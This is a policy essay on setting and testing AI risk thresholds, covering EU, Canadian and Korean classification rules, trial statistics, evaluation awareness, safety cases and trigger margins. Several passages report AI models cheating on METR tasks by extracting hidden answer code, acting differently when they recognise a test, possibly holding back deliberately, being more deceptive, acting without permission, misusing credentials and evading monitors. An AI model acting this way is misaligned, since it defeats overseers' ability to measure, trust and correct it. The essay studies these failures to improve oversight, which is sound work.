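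A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their reliability or performance at work. A provider also cannot avoid the tier merely by requiring a person to approve each result or by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It has to document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

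The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines, but the drafts appeared only in May. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it expects national regulators to follow them.

### Classifying a recruitment tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads the CVs sent in for a vacancy, extracts each applicant's degrees, employers and dates, and stores them in a database that recruiters can search. (The product is invented.) The company can classify it by answering five questions:

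1. Does the software do anything the Act bans? No.
2. Is it a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself? No.
3. Does it have a listed use? Yes, because the entry on recruitment covers the analysis of job applications.
4. Does it meet a condition for exemption? Yes, because it organises information without judging it. The draft guidelines give almost the same example.
5. Does it profile applicants? No, because it records facts and draws no conclusions about the person.

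The software is therefore not high-risk. The company writes down this reasoning, registers the product and has no further duties under the high-risk rules.

Now the company adds a score from 0 to 100 for how well each applicant fits the job. The software no longer performs a narrow procedural task, because the score influences who gets an interview. The software also profiles applicants, which alone would rule out the exemption. It is therefore high-risk, even if a recruiter reads every CV and can ignore the score.

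The duties also depend on timing. If the company sells the scoring version to private employers in November 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply until someone significantly changes its design. The rules will probably apply at once to a competitor that adds the same score to its own product in January 2028, so two identical tools could compete for years under different duties.

The score makes this case easy to judge, but smaller changes are harder. The draft guidelines exempt the searchable database, yet they treat software as high-risk if it finds profiles that match a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for everyone with five years' experience also gets a list of matching profiles. The Commission seems to have had trouble with the database example, since the draft describes it as a narrow procedural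 task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks.

### Canada's levels and South Korea's list

Canada's federal government has graded its own automated decisions since 2019 under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

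| Level | Score | Expected effects | Expert review | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | None required | The system alone |
| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | The system alone |
| III | 51% to 75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision |
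| IV | 76% to 100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision |

This scale is more proportionate than a single high-risk tier because it sets different duties for a parking permit and a deportation. It also reduces a system's score by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk. A system that scores 54%, for example, would fall from Level III to Level II, because the deduction brings its score to about 46%. At Level II, no person has to make the final decision. Good documentation and consultation can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision, which may be the most important safeguard for the person affected.

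The Canadian levels measure how serious a decision is, not how often the system gets it wrong. An accurate system and an error-prone one that make the same kind of decision could receive similar scores. The directive also binds only federal departments, so it would not cover a private company's recruitment tool.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to private companies as well. An AI system is "high-impact" if it is used in a listed area, such as energy, health care, transport, hiring or loans, and could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. Operators of such systems must manage risks, explain results as far as they can, protect users and provide human oversight. An operator that is unsure whether its system qualifies may ask the science ministry for a ruling. This helps settle doubtful cases, but the maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly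 $20,000) gives a large company little reason to worry about misclassifying its system.

### Whether the EU's categories follow risk

The European Commission maintains in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), which cover regulated products, that the AI Act classes only systems with significant risks as high-risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. But Koessler and colleagues point out that the Act does not define the boundaries between its categories in those terms, so the boundaries are not risk thresholds. For example, a bakery that scores ten job applicants a year and a supermarket chain that scores 200,000 both use a high-risk system.

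Within the high-risk tier, some duties vary with the provider's size. The Omnibus extended simplified documentation to "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 employees and, according to Orrick, a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Like the American states' revenue test, these limits reflect what a company can afford, not how much harm it could do. For example, a start-up with ten employees could sell its scoring tool to a hundred large employers.

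The categories also don't account for the baseline risk, the harm done by the human process that the system replaces. The table uses invented error rates to compare the scoring tool with the exempt database. It counts the qualified applicants an employer wrongly rejects out of every 1,000.

| Tool | Rejected without the tool | Rejected with it | Marginal harm | EU tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants | 80 | 50 | −30 | High-risk |
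| Copies CVs into a database | 5 | 20 | +15 | Exempt |

In the first row, the scoring tool makes fewer mistakes than tired recruiters. In the second, the database software misreads foreign qualifications that a clerk would have copied correctly. The full set of duties applies to the scoring tool even though it reduces harm, while almost none apply to the database, which adds harm. These numbers may not be typical, but no one could identify such a case from the classification alone.

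*AI Risk Assessment* (2024), by Claudio Novelli and co-authors, proposes a finer method that judges a system in specific scenarios, using a model of risk from climate science. The level of risk depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, and how well others can respond. The assessor then weighs the rights and interests on each side in a proportionality test. Under this approach, a tool that scores applicants for a weekend job could face lighter duties than one used by the only large employer in a region.

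The method would fix many of the problems with broad categories, but it requires many more judgements. If the provider makes these judgements, it can choose a favourable scenario or assume that rejected applicants will easily find other work. A regulator could make them instead, but it would need enough staff to examine thousands of systems.

Another weakness is how the law treats general-purpose chatbots. A system counts as high-risk only if its provider intends it for a listed use, and a chatbot's provider can exclude recruitment in its terms of use. If an employer then adapts the chatbot to rank applicants, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties designed for software companies. The law still covers the use, but responsibility passes to the employer, which is less able to test the model than the original provider.

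### The defence of categories

The main practical argument for categories is that they are predictable and easy to apply. A company can classify a product from a description of its purpose before writing any code. Estimating marginal risk is harder because it requires error rates for both the system and the people it replaces, and few employers know, for example, how many good applicants their recruiters wrongly reject.

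The evidence on predictability is mixed, however. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German appliedAI Institute applied the draft Act's risk categories to 106 AI systems used in companies. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The exemption in the final Act and the dozens of worked examples in the draft guidelines should have reduced the number of unclear cases, but the trouble over the CV database suggests that many remain.

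The argument from rights is stronger. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 qualified applicants in the example are disabled. Recruiters wrongly reject 8 of them and 72 of the other 900, or 80 in total. The scoring tool wrongly rejects 30 of the disabled applicants and 20 of the others, or 50 in total. Total harm falls by more than a third, but a disabled applicant is almost four times as likely to be wrongly rejected by the tool as by the recruiters. The tool would still pass a rule based only on total harm.

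A risk threshold could allow for this by counting groups separately. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds tend to favour general welfare over individual liberties, but note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for people in places such as schools and hospitals. Someone would have to choose the groups in advance, though, and might overlook one. Even if a limit on the error rate kept errors rare, a rejected applicant would still need records and an explanation to find out why the system turned them down.

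Misclassifying a system also matters less when its tier requires checks than when it imposes a ban. The maker of the scoring tool can still sell it after some paperwork and testing. Estimated risk matters again at this stage, because the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until they judge it acceptable. The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, so providers have much the same discretion as frontier AI developers have under their own frameworks.

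The EU can also correct its categories as evidence comes in. The Commission may add conditions for exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems with listed uses are harmless, and must remove one if the evidence shows this is necessary to maintain protection. But only providers of high-risk systems have to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. Regulators will therefore learn much more about tools like the scoring software, which may be safer than its tier implies, than about exempt tools like the database.

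## What must be assumed when the system is learned

A threshold is useful only if someone can show which side of it a system is on. Engineers can do this for a reactor by combining the failure rates of its parts. An AI model has no parts whose failure rates can be combined this way, so its developer has to test the model as a whole and make assumptions about what the results mean.

### Machines with parts and models without them

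In a hypothetical reactor, the cooling system works as long as one of its two pumps starts, and each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. The operator can work this out by testing each pump, or by looking up the records of similar pumps at other plants, without ever seeing the whole cooling system fail.

Wisakanto and colleagues describe the same method for power grids, where analysts map the generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates. They point out that neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, do not divide into parts this way, despite much research into their inner workings. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and no engineer specifies what each one should do. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has described modern AI as grown more than designed, according to Fortune (2026). As Lee,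 Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, developers therefore discover a model's abilities after training instead of defining them beforehand.

A model can also fail when no part is worn or broken. Unlike a pump, it may reach the goal it was given in an unforeseen way that bypasses a safeguard. Wisakanto and colleagues conclude that the probability of failure changes over time, so an average time between failures means little.

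The contrast between reactors and AI products has limits. Reactors have human operators, whose mistakes are hard to predict. Testers can measure the failure rates of some ordinary parts of AI products, such as filters and checks on users, but they lack a failure rate for the model itself.

### How many clean trials are enough

Testers who don't have failure rates for a model's parts can count how often the whole model fails. A trial might be one attempt to get dangerous instructions out of the model, which fails if it gives them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Testers who see no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to rule out a rate above 1% at that confidence, and about 30,000 to rule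 out a rate above 1 in 10,000.

The same rule shows why testing parts separately takes fewer trials. Testing two pumps for a failure rate of 1 in 100 each takes about 600 clean trials in all, while testing the whole cooling system for a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000.

The 95% confidence level is only a convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) instead derives the sample size from how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. It should allow release only when the odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 100 or lower. If the regulator starts with even odds, the clean record has to be 100 times as likely to come from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one.

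Kaur's example counts a model as dangerous if it fails in 1% of trials and as acceptable if it fails half as often. The required number of clean trials is the smallest *n* for which

[(1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005)]ⁿ ≤ 1/100

which is 915. The simplest calculation asks only how often the dangerous model would pass by luck, and finds that this chance drops to 1% after 459 clean trials. But the acceptable model also fails sometimes, and has only a 10% chance of getting through 459 trials without a failure. The clean record is then 10 times as likely to come from the acceptable model, not 100 times, so the regulator needs about twice as many trials.

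| Failure rate to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | Kaur's rule, with costs of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,097 |

Kaur's rule makes the value judgement visible, but it would work badly as a pass mark. A model that fails at the acceptable rate of 0.5% has only a 1% chance of completing 915 trials without a failure, so a regulator who required this would reject nearly every such model. The result also depends on the starting odds. A developer who started with odds of 9 to 1 that its model was acceptable would need only 478 failure-free trials, so someone other than the developer should choose the odds.

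All these figures assume independent trials, but testers often write many prompts from the same template. Kaur gives a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 prompts count as about 8,800 independent ones, and a clean record rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 2,900.

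Existing test sets are much smaller than that. The largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and the well-known AdvBench has 520. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 95% chance of passing AdvBench without a failure, so a regulator can learn almost nothing about harms that rare from a clean result. Kaur advises developers to report the bound that the test supports (in this case, a failure rate below 1 in 174) and to rely on other kinds of evidence for the rarest harms.

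### Six assumptions

Even a very large number of clean trials supports a claim that a model will stay below a threshold in real use only if:

1. testing brought out the model's full ability
2. the model behaves in use as it did under test
3. the model, its tools and its users stay as they were when tested
4. failures are independent of one another
5. ability grows smoothly between tests
6. the list of ways to cause harm is complete.

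### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it, but a failed attempt does not prove that the model lacks it. If elicitation falls short, a model can cross a threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose attackers in the invented case use a model in half of their attempts, and testers measure its uplift at the permitted 1.2. If attackers learned to get an uplift of 1.8 from it, the model would add four times the allowed increase.

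thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argued that no test team can bring out everything that the internet will find after release, so companies should set thresholds with that in mind. The form of the test matters too. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's warning that people extract harmful information through gradual escalation, so a model may handle the first message well and fail by the fifth. A test that sends only single messages would miss this.

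Testers may also be unsure what to count as ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people a few minutes to a day. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

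| How METR scores the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a regulator required extra review for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed it would depend on how METR scored cheating. Counting a cheated task as a failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating, while counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That conclusion may well be right,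 but it depended on an assumption of steady progress when the direct measurement had failed.

Better elicitation can provide far more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Kaur imagines a team of expert testers whose campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Three independent failures would cut the odds by a factor of 729, more than enough for the regulator who demanded a factor of 100. The testers would first have to measure their success rate on a model known to have the ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. Each campaign counts as a single trial, however many messages it contains, because the testers learn from every reply.

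### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the test does not measure its behaviour in use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reported in March that this awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

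Anthropic has tried to measure how often this happens. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an automated judge scored whether awareness of the test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding of such an influence in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, readers cannot correct the many results it makes suspect.

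*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually worry about the opposite, that models will behave better when they think someone is watching. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. They did so in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

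The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than their awareness of being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. In an experiment to check this, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

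The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the results cover one kind of safe behaviour, not dangerous abilities. They still show that developers can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by simply lowering every score. That awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on what the model thinks the testers want. A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately hold back, which would make its score too low and the model seem safer than it is.

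One response is to make tests resemble real use more closely. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a method in which models suspect they are being tested about as rarely as they do in real use. In 8 of 11 comparisons involving types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half, the method predicted the new rate better than the previous model's record did. But according to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that models can still notice inconsistencies in simulated tool replies, and that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

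### Changes after the test

A test result describes a particular model with particular tools and users. If any of these changes, the result may no longer apply. Lee and colleagues note that this particularly affects organisations that build products on someone else's model, because the supplier can update it without notice. One of their examples is a government system that helps to evaluate tenders. If officials tested it in March and the supplier changed the model in April, the test record would describe the earlier version.

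An update can also make behaviour worse. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said that the new model was more deceptive and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. OpenAI would have missed these problems if it had relied on the predecessor's results instead of testing the new version.

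Sometimes the tested version of a model differs from the released one from the start. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR studied an early version of the model that became Mythos 5.2, and that version was stronger at AI research than the released model. Testing the stronger version erred on the side of caution, but in other cases the tested version could be the weaker one. Testing a stronger version also does not cover changes in use, such as a customer connecting the model to a laboratory robot or a payment system that no tester had considered. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it said it could sometimes improve models without major new training runs and would need automated tests that could keep up. A rule that requires new tests only after a large training run would miss such improvements.

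### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often put several safeguards in a row so that one can catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 1 dangerous request in 100, and their failures are independent, both miss the same request once in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of each filter's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as a request in a language that neither handles well. The chance that both fail is then

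0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108

or about 1 in 900. The first term is the shared failures and the second is the coincidences. The table shows the effect of other shares and of a third filter that has the same weakness.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two filters both miss | Three filters all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
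| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

If a tenth of failures are shared, the third filter adds almost no protection. The developer would do better to find the common cause or add a different kind of safeguard.

Shared causes of failure are likely in AI. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a trick that works for one user works for all, whereas a worn pump at one reactor does not wear out the pumps at others. Two monitors that both read a model's chain of thought will both miss a plan that the model leaves out of it. Tests can also fail together. Kaur argues that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, a series of tests can provide no more evidence than that strategy reveals.

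Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has said it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. It now combines isolation with monitoring, security controls and efforts to train models to behave well. These layers differ more from one another than two filters do, though a capable enough model might still defeat several of them in the same way.

Developers can measure how much two filters' failures overlap fairly easily by sending the same varied attacks through both. If each filter misses 1% of 10,000 attacks, developers should expect one attack to get past both when the failures are independent, and about 11 when a tenth are shared. This test covers only the attacks that the testers thought of, but it is much better than multiplying the two failure rates, which assumes the failures are independent.

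### Jumps between tests

Nobody can test a model continuously, so developers assume that its abilities will not change much between tests. If its abilities jump, the model can be well below a threshold in one test and far above it by the next.

An older example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research finding that it emerged fully over a fivefold increase in training compute. The post argues that something important could therefore change over a threefold increase or less, and that a company testing at wider compute intervals could have such a change occur between two tests.

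Progress can also speed up without any sudden jump. METR found that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports this finding along with the criticisms that Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public version of the study and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. These criticisms matter more for whether AI caused the acceleration than for how often to test. If a company tests every six months and leaves a margin for six months of progress at the old pace, progress at twice that pace uses up the margin in three months.

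### Harms missing from the list

A risk estimate adds up the risks from only those scenarios that someone thought to include. In the invented case, the model adds an estimated 0.08 percentage points of risk a year, against a limit of 0.1. The model is within the limit only if the listed scenarios account for at least 80% of the true added risk. If they account for half, the model adds 0.16 points.

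Nuclear analysts have the same problem, which they call completeness uncertainty, but they have studied a few kinds of reactor for decades, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The Hugging Face breach exposed one such gap.

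Wisakanto and colleagues propose a more systematic search. Assessors go through what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect, and look for routes to harm from each. They also work backwards from possible harms. The search should catch scenarios that developers missed by concentrating on familiar dangers, but it cannot find dangers that nobody can imagine. To allow for those, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer in the risk estimate.

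### Safety cases

None of the six assumptions is certain, so a developer should at least write them down, with the evidence for each. METR did this briefly in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, on the grounds that its abilities were on trend and that nothing important for risk had changed in its architecture, its training incentives or what it could access. Anyone who later learned that one of these had changed would know to re-examine the conclusion.

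A safety case does the same thing more thoroughly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Lee and colleagues divide a case into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. The main claim for the invented model is that it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, and the developer might support that claim as follows.

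| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift is at most 1.8 without safeguards | Trials with people; campaigns by expert testers | Users find a better way to prompt the model |
| Attackers use the model in at most 10% of attempts | Thousands of attacks on the filters | One trick gets past every filter |
| Other routes to harm add very little | A documented search for scenarios | A route that nobody listed |
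| These claims hold until the next assessment | Monitoring; a rule for when to retest | An update, a new tool or a jump in ability |

The first two claims give the estimate of 0.08 points, since 1% × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08%. The last column is the most useful because reviewers can see from it where to look for trouble, and the developer can see which events should reopen the case.

The structure does not make weak evidence stronger. The claims in the table depend on small trials and the skill of the testers, whereas an aircraft maker can support a claim about a whole aircraft with tested parts and fixed specifications. OpenAI attributes this difference in rigour to the new complexity that emerges at each level of ability.

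A developer writing a case for its own product also has an interest in the outcome. Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited outsiders should check each case, and that a registry should keep each version of it. Outside review helps only if the reviewers can publish what they find. METR warned that its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was not robust formal oversight, partly because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

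### Wider margins and monitoring after release

A margin between the estimate and the limit can absorb small errors. The invented model's true figure can be up to 25% above the estimate without breaching the limit. If errors in elicitation, the filters' success rate and the list of scenarios each added 10% to the gap, the true figure would be 0.08 × 1.1³, or about 0.106, which is over the limit of 0.1. A developer could halve the estimate it is willing to accept, which would leave room for errors several times as large. But no ordinary margin would cover a mistake about shared failures, which made it about 11 times as likely that both filters fail.

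Monitoring after release can find such mistakes because real use supplies far more trials than any test. If a service handles 3 million relevant requests without a detected failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 in a million. That bound assumes the monitors catch every failure. If they catch only half, it doubles to 2 in a million. Monitoring real use also removes the need to guess how users behave, and gives models fewer cues that they are being tested.

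The main weakness of monitoring is that it finds harm after the model is in use. This is acceptable for errors that a company can correct, but not for an attack that kills thousands. Monitors therefore have to count earlier and less serious events, such as a dangerous request that gets past the first filter, much as the NRC uses core damage to judge the risk of deaths. The developer of an open-weights model cannot monitor copies that run on other people's computers, so its case has to rest almost entirely on what it learned before release.

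OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests and monitoring with a third method, adversarial auditing. Automated auditors with a lot of computing power search for bad behaviour and have found models that used other people's credentials and invented records, according to Infobae. These searches depend less on a fixed list of scenarios, so they can find problems that nobody wrote a test for.

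A record with few incidents may mean that a system behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI detected and reported it, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they could have learned to evade the monitors. Outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour, and tests before release do not give them that access.

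## Where to place the trigger and how much scrutiny it should bring

Measurement error is one reason to begin scrutiny below the limit, and another is that a trigger placed at the limit would go off too late. Developers test at intervals, their models improve between tests, and a company needs weeks or months to build safeguards after a worrying result.

### Calculating the margin

Suppose a regulator measures ability by the length of task that a developer's best model can complete, and requires strong safeguards for any model that can complete tasks longer than 48 hours. (The numbers are invented.) Ability doubles every four months, the developer tests every six months, and safeguards take two months to put in place. In the worst case, the model tests just below the trigger, so nobody acts. It improves for six months until the next test, then for two more while the developer works on safeguards.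 Its ability doubles twice in those eight months, so the regulator must set the trigger at 12 hours, a quarter of the limit, to keep the model within 48 hours until the safeguards are ready.

Tests may also understate ability. If the true figure is 1.5 times the measured one, a model that measures 12 hours can already do 18-hour tasks, and would reach 72 hours eight months later. The trigger then has to come down to 8 hours, a sixth of the limit. The general rule is:

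trigger = limit ÷ (*e* × 2ⁿ)

Here *e* is the factor by which tests understate ability, and *n* is the number of doublings from one test until the safeguards prompted by the next test are ready. The table shows how the trigger moves if the developer tests more or less often.

| Time between tests | Trigger if tests are accurate | Trigger if tests understate ability by a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
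| 12 months | 9% of the limit | 6% |
| 6 months | 25% | 17% |
| 3 months | 42% | 28% |
| 1 month | 59% | 40% |
| Continuous testing | 71% | 47% |

More frequent testing lets the regulator raise the trigger and leave more models alone. The gain shrinks as the tests get closer together, and even continuous testing would raise the trigger only to 71%, because safeguards still take two months to put in place. The regulator would not have to allow for those two months if the developer prepared safeguards in advance or stopped work on the model as soon as it reached the trigger. With six-monthly tests, a firm promise to stop would let the regulator raise the trigger from 25% to 35%, and so leave a company that is willing to pause alone for longer.

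The doubling time is the least certain input. If it fell to two months, eight months would contain four doublings, and the trigger would have to be set at one-sixteenth of the limit. A regulator should therefore recalculate the margin after every round of tests. Even with updated inputs, the formula cannot account for a sudden jump in ability.

In the invented case with a 1% baseline, the regulator calls for outside testing at a fifth of the allowed increase. If added risk also doubles every four months, that margin covers the eight months only if estimates understate the risk by no more than a factor of 1.25. Given how wide the estimates are, a fifth looks too high.

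### What false alarms cost

A lower trigger catches more models that would never have come near the limit. If the regulator sets the trigger at a sixth of the limit and the tests are accurate, scrutiny begins more than ten months before the model could reach the limit. The developer may replace the model in that time.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the scrutiny costs. A step pays for itself when

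chance that the model is over the limit > cost of the step ÷ harm it would prevent

Suppose releasing a model over the limit would do $5 billion of expected harm. Extra tests costing $1 million are worth running if the chance that the model is over the limit exceeds 1 in 5,000, while a pause costing $1 billion is worth it only if that chance exceeds 1 in 5. These figures assume that each step would prevent all of the harm. If the tests caught only half of the dangerous models, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 2,500 to justify them. Cheap steps can therefore start early, on weak evidence, while expensive ones should wait for stronger evidence.

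False alarms also burden users. While preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT may ask a user to review the suspicious action, but a task run through the company's programming interface stops. Some affected users are defenders looking for flaws in their own systems, so an overly sensitive safeguard can leave those systems exposed for longer.

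### Three alarms in practice

Google sets an alert threshold below the level of ability it considers critical. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, quote the company's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, released in March 2025. For cyberattacks, the critical level was help that could cut the cost of a major attack tenfold or more. The model crossed the alert threshold in tests on cyberattack tasks. Google could not tell when a later version would reach the critical level, but thought it possible within a few months. It sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place.

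This is how an early trigger should work, though the warning was short. If ability doubles every four months, a trigger at half the limit gives four months' notice, which is too little for a company that tests twice a year.

Two months later, Anthropic's bioweapon trial gave a result much closer to the company's limit. Claude Opus 4 had an uplift of 2.53, against a limit of 2.8, with a wide margin of error. According to Newman and colleagues, Anthropic also reported substantially increased risk in some of the steps toward acquiring such a weapon. The company applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections as a precaution. These guard against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer forbidden questions of every kind.

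Anthropic still acted late by the standard of the margin calculation. Added risk grows with uplift minus one, so Opus 4 was at 85% of the limit (1.53 out of 1.8). The smaller Sonnet 4, with an uplift of 1.70, was at 39% (0.70 out of 1.8), so a trigger at a quarter of the limit would have applied to both.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, based on internal tests from the previous few days and experts' assessments. A model is Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. The results were preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet established that Astra could do either. It nevertheless paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, monitored the model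 whenever it acted as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. It also told the Trump administration that it would delay the release, as a White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The evidence improved over the next 25 days. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the material had been in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that were not in the test. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke the security of both.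 On 1 September OpenAI classified the model as Critical.

By then, OpenAI had also tested the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests disguised with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, leaving 8.5% for the filters behind it to catch. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, Sol did so 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, and the company initially gave only a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber abilities.

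Acting on "cannot rule out" was the right decision, because waiting for proof would have meant 25 more days of work under the old controls. But Astra was probably already past the threshold when the alarm was raised. No safety margin remained, and only a halt could make up for that. OpenAI's early warning had come in February, when it released the first model it treated as High. It strengthened its filters with each later launch, but did not use the six months to settle the security rules for a Critical model.

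### Matching the response to the risk

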